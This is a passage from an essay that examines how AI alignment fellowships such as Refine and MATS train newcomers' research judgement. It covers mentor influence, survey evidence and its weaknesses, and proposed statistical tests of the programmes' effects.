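That answers the worry that participants will adopt a mentor's conclusions, but Kulveit was worried that they would adopt the mentor's concepts. A newcomer may disagree with a mentor about whether inner or outer alignment is harder and still, as Akash warned, take the division between them for granted. Wentworth acknowledged that his evidence didn't quite address this. A mentor could check for it by asking participants to describe the problem in writing before and after the exercise, and seeing how much of the mentor's vocabulary had replaced their own.

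Wentworth advised most groups not to copy the exercise, because it was relatively costly.

### Five years, or two

Wentworth had the impression, from what he called very limited data, that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first bad idea to plausibly useful work. He thought they could go much faster by actively looking for flaws in their own plans, and that experience with related problems also helped. He had spent about five years on such problems before he started on alignment, and estimated that this had saved him three or four years, so it didn't save him time overall. He guessed that people progress more slowly if they concentrate on the details of one approach and rarely argue with anyone who sees the problem differently.

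He also had the impression, which he described as very tentative and subjective, that the summer course had saved the median participant about three years. He meant that they were proposing projects about as good as those of a typical person three years further along.

If the course saved about a dozen participants three years each, that would be roughly 36 years saved in one summer. A reader argued that improving and expanding the course would then clearly be worth more than Wentworth's own research. Wentworth still valued his research more, because he thought the field would soon need technical progress before it could make good use of many more people.

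Both estimates depend on one person's sense of how newcomers usually develop. Wentworth had trained these participants and spent two days teaching them to predict his opinions, so their ideas might have seemed more mature to him than to anyone else. The participants had also passed a selection process, and may not have needed five years even without his training. Someone could have tested the second estimate by mixing the participants' project ideas with ideas from people one, three and five years into the field, and asking several researchers to rate them without knowing who wrote each one.

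### Refine's search for new agendas

Adam Shimi, one of the three reviewers who tried peer review on the Alignment Forum, wanted researchers with agendas radically different from existing ones, so he ran a programme called Refine at the AI safety company Conjecture from August to October 2022. He worried that specialist mentors would draw participants into their own approaches, so he didn't assign any and gave general feedback to all five participants himself. He planned for them to spend two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how people can know anything about alignment, then ten weeks proposing ideas, getting feedback and writing.

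In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi counted no successes among the five participants. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing an agenda. A fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working directly on alignment.

He gave several reasons. He had advertised mainly on websites and chat groups connected with effective altruism and LessWrong, so the applicants were alike in many ways and he was never going to find a linguist or a sociologist. He had also looked for people who could tolerate the difficulties of independent research, come up with their own ideas and learn from mistakes, and who wanted to start on alignment theory at once. Each participant needed to improve in at least one of these.

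He also thought he had taught the wrong things first. The group had mostly discussed two of his ideas and received feedback on their own. In hindsight, he would have started with explicit exercises, a brief overview of existing research and an attempt to find flaws in people's theories of alignment. He concluded that even a programme meant to produce radically new ideas should begin by teaching existing ones.

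All five participants said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. They published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants had come to understand the problem deeply, though others were negative. Some participants had already been working in alignment before Refine.

Five people are too few to show that the approach can't work. A programme that gave each participant a 10% chance of developing a radically new and worthwhile agenda would be remarkably successful, but 59% of groups of five would produce none (0.9⁵). Even with a 45% chance per person, about one group in 20 would produce none. Shimi also counted only a few weeks after the programme ended, and a new agenda may take years to develop.

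By then he doubted the goal itself. He thought that training people to find new directions left the next generation to answer the hard question of what would actually solve alignment. He preferred to work on that question directly and planned no more cohorts, partly because MATS was already training people in alignment theory. He expected MATS to miss mainly people from very different backgrounds.

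### Apprenticeship at MATS

Unlike Refine, MATS gives each fellow a mentor. In its winter 2023-24 programme of 63 fellows, MATS found that mentors most often shaped their fellows' choice of project, while some assigned a topic or offered a list. By the fellows' estimates, the median mentor spent two hours a week communicating with each fellow, or about 20 hours over the ten weeks.

Fellows disagreed about how much guidance they wanted. One said their work would have been far less valuable without their mentor's advice on research directions. Another liked the intellectual freedom of having a mentor who knew the project only in outline, but would still have preferred more involvement.

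Nanda's group started with about a month of remote training. Trainees watched him do research live, criticised papers and discussed open problems with him. They then worked in pairs on a two-week project, and ten of the 30 went on to the main programme. A trainee from an earlier round said the training had made them both more confident in their intuitions and more sceptical, a combination they noted was unusual.

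A fellow has good reasons to agree with a mentor who may later write their reference. MATS recognised a version of this problem, and in the winter of 2022-23 it introduced staff who gave fellows individual help with research strategy. It kept this role separate from evaluation so that fellows could raise problems they wouldn't take to their mentors. A year later, MATS had largely replaced these staff with research managers, who also report to mentors on how fellows are doing. Mentors liked the reports, and MATS had said it would share information only with fellows' consent. But a fellow who doubts the mentor's whole approach may be less willing to tell a research manager.

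### Whether to teach originality

One of MATS's directors said in a discussion with readers that a programme can fail in two opposite ways. If newcomers learn nothing from experts, the field fills with overconfident people who make basic mistakes. If they all defer to their mentors, nobody questions the existing approaches. MATS tried to avoid both by selecting people who could absorb a mentor's way of thinking, then encouraging them to examine their assumptions and argue with other fellows.

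In 2023 a critic urged MATS not to put too much weight on originality. The critic disagreed with Shimi's call for many more approaches to alignment and thought that five to seven, or even fewer, were probably best given how little time and money the field had. The critic believed that a handful of sound approaches used together would cover most of the problem, and that developers were more likely to adopt approaches that already had some momentum.

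The director replied that MATS didn't try to maximise originality. The director thought good original research came from combining knowledge of several disciplines with technical depth and careful reasoning, but also saw some chance that alignment would need a radically new approach. MATS was planning workshops on originality for that summer. Both sides expected newcomers to learn a lot of existing work, and they disagreed mainly about whether the existing approaches would be enough.

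A different critic imagined two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on ELK for a few months, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical AI governance. Bob spends the same months on debate between AIs, gets some small results and feels he is making progress. The critic thought Alice had learned more. A defender of MATS's approach answered that the critic was far too sure these problems were hopeless, and pointed to an experiment in which more persuasive AI debaters led to more truthful answers. The defender argued that nobody would have run it if everyone had given up as Alice did.

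The answer depends on whether the obstacles Alice saw were real. Anyone who evaluates a fellowship by counting papers will prefer Bob either way.

Refine had difficulty recruiting outsiders, which suggests trying another way to get original ideas. A commenter under Wentworth's post, who was senior in another discipline and acknowledged an interest in the matter, proposed inviting a few established researchers from other fields to alignment workshops and pairing the best of them with experts. These researchers would already have different concepts, so they wouldn't need to invent them during a three-month course. A bad invitation would waste one workshop place for a few days.

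### Grades and surveys

MATS asked its winter 2023-24 fellows to rate their own research taste out of ten at the beginning and end of the programme. A 5 meant they could tell when they were stuck but might not find a better direction, and an 8 meant they could usually find and pursue good directions independently. The average rating rose by 1.35 points, nearly half the distance between those two levels. Mentors also rated the fellows' taste, giving an average of 7.2, but they did so only once, halfway through, so their ratings can't show whether it improved.

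Fellows also wrote research plans, which ten MATS alumni graded. They gave up to 20 points for explaining a danger from AI, 40 for explaining how the research would reduce it, and 40 for the planned work. The median total was 76 out of 100. There were no earlier plans to compare these with, and mentors had already helped to shape most of the projects. Graders from the same programme might also reward the habits it had taught them.

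Outside funders provide a somewhat more independent check. Of the 42 fellows who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund to continue their work, 30 got a grant. But one of the fund's grantmakers had held a workshop at MATS on how the fund makes decisions, so the fellows knew its criteria better than most applicants did.

In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four programmes answered a survey by MATS. They made up 46% of those alumni.

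| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---:|
| Working on alignment, in a job or independently | 78% |
| Had published alignment research during or since MATS | 68% |
| Peers were a significant or the most valuable part of MATS | 82% |
| Mentorship was a significant or the most valuable part | 72% |

The people who didn't reply could change the first figure a great deal. The share of all alumni working on alignment would be 36% if none of them were, and 90% if all of them were. The true share is probably between the two, but alumni who left the field have less reason to fill in a survey about it.

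The most common publication was a LessWrong post. Of those asked about their publications, 78% said the work possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS, and only 8% said MATS had made it much better. One alumnus most valued quickly absorbing experienced researchers' view of the world. Wentworth's exercise was meant to teach much the same thing. Kulveit would presumably ask how much of their own view the alumnus kept.

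A few alumni described downsides. One said they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job. Another came away feeling they didn't belong in AI safety, though they wondered whether this was useful to find out.

MATS surveyed alumni again in 2025 and got 123 replies. Respondents could say how MATS had helped them.

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---:|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
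| Strengthened their résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |

The accompanying analysis concludes that connections and credentials dominate the list, although skill ranks first. The conclusion makes more sense if you combine résumés, connections and references, which have 75 mentions in total. Even the answer about skill doesn't distinguish judgement from, say, faster programming.

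The survey's employment figures are hard to believe. They place all 18 respondents from one recent cohort at leading AI companies and 94% of them at AI safety organisations. Either the categories overlap heavily or someone coded them wrongly.

Neither survey had a comparison group, and many fellows would have worked on alignment anyway. In winter 2023-24, 24% said that without MATS they would have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and another 13% said they would have done it with one. Getting a job is also a poor measure of judgement when a reference from the fellowship helped the person get hired.

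### The shortage of mentors

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. They said the field has plenty of talented beginners but too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so organisations hire those who need little supervision, even when they have money for more staff. This leaves beginners with fewer places to learn the judgement that would make them employable.

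Interviewees called research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. Some teams at frontier AI companies now have AI agents build whole features, and they found that experienced engineers used the agents much better than junior engineers, who often accepted bad code. Within two to five years, organisations expected to need fewer junior staff to do technical work and more people who could decide what the AI should do. Most of the technical organisations expected people who create new research approaches to become more valuable within two years, so the argument about originality may soon affect who gets hired.

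Organisations also said that a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell whether someone can do research independently or does well only under close supervision. If three months of observation isn't enough for employers to tell, the publications and mentors' ratings from those months aren't enough either.

Employers relied most on their own experience of working with a candidate or on a recommendation from someone they trusted. They wanted mentors to write standard evaluations covering taste and independence as well as speed. These evaluations would reduce employers' uncertainty but also give fellows another reason to please their mentors, unless mentors gave credit for well-argued disagreement.

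The interviews record impressions. An organisation that runs fellowships collected them and concluded that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring. The shortage is easier to believe, because mentors have also reported being short of time. In the winter 2023-24 survey by MATS, 95% of mentors said that taking on one more fellow would have slowed progress on their own projects.

### Leaving a mentor's subject

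Better evidence about mentoring comes from other sciences. In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) studied the careers of nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. To separate what mentors teach from the advantage of having a famous mentor, they looked at protégés whose mentors had not yet won a prize but later did. They compared these protégés with similar ones whose mentors had similar records but never won.

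The protégés of future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win prizes or reach comparable distinction. However, the most successful protégés worked on original topics instead of their mentors' and wrote at most a small fraction of their papers with them.

This supports part of what Szegedy and Gorbunov said, but it doesn't support ignoring mentors, since the protégés seem to have learned something valuable from them. They may have learned how to recognise an important problem, a skill they could then apply to a different subject. Alternatively, future prizewinners may have been better at spotting talented students, and the most able students may have been the most likely to leave. The study also measured recognition, not good judgement.

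Scientific training lasts for years, while a fellow may spend only 20 hours talking to a mentor. An apprenticeship in a mentor's topic could still be a good start if fellows later move on. MATS could check which alumni still work on their mentor's topic two or three years later, and compare their research with that of alumni who changed topics.

### Comparing those who just got in with those who just missed

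A better test of a fellowship would compare 60 applicants just above the cut-off with 60 just below it, because these two groups should be much more alike than fellows and applicants in general. A year later, everyone would write a research plan, and a panel that didn't know who had attended would decide whether each plan was worth funding.

If about half of each group passed, the standard error of the difference between them would be

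√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.091,

or about nine percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 times as large as the standard error, which is about 26 points. The test would probably notice if the fellowship raised the pass rate from 37% to 63%. It would miss a rise from 45% to 55% about four times out of five, even though such a rise would be well worth having. Detecting it reliably would take about 390 people in each group.

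The numbers at MATS make this harder. In summer 2026 it made 126 offers and put 63 people on the waiting list, so the two groups would include nearly half of those with offers and almost everyone on the list. Many of them wouldn't be close to the cut-off. Each stream also ranks its own applicants, so there is no single cut-off. Mentors could instead name pairs of applicants they find it hard to choose between and toss a coin for the place. With 20 pairs in each cohort and three cohorts a year, it would take six and a half years to reach 390 pairs.

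Some rejected applicants would join other fellowships. The comparison would then show what MATS adds over the next best option, which is useful to a funder but could make mentoring look less effective than it is. The organisers would also have to pay people to take part a year later, because rejected applicants have little reason to help.

A scored test would need fewer people than a pass-fail test. Both groups could read descriptions of 40 experiments that researchers had run but not yet published, and predict which ones had produced something useful. With 60 people in each group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.51 standard deviations. If everyone had taken a similar test when they applied, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.7, the detectable difference would fall to about 0.37 standard deviations. The test couldn't cover ideas about AI systems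 that don't exist yet, but it would measure judgement more directly than whether someone gets a job.

Mentors should take the same test, because some of their predictions will be wrong. Fellows who have learned to judge research should do better than the rejected applicants even on the experiments their own mentors got wrong. Fellows who have only learned to copy their mentors will do worse than the applicants on those experiments and better on the rest.
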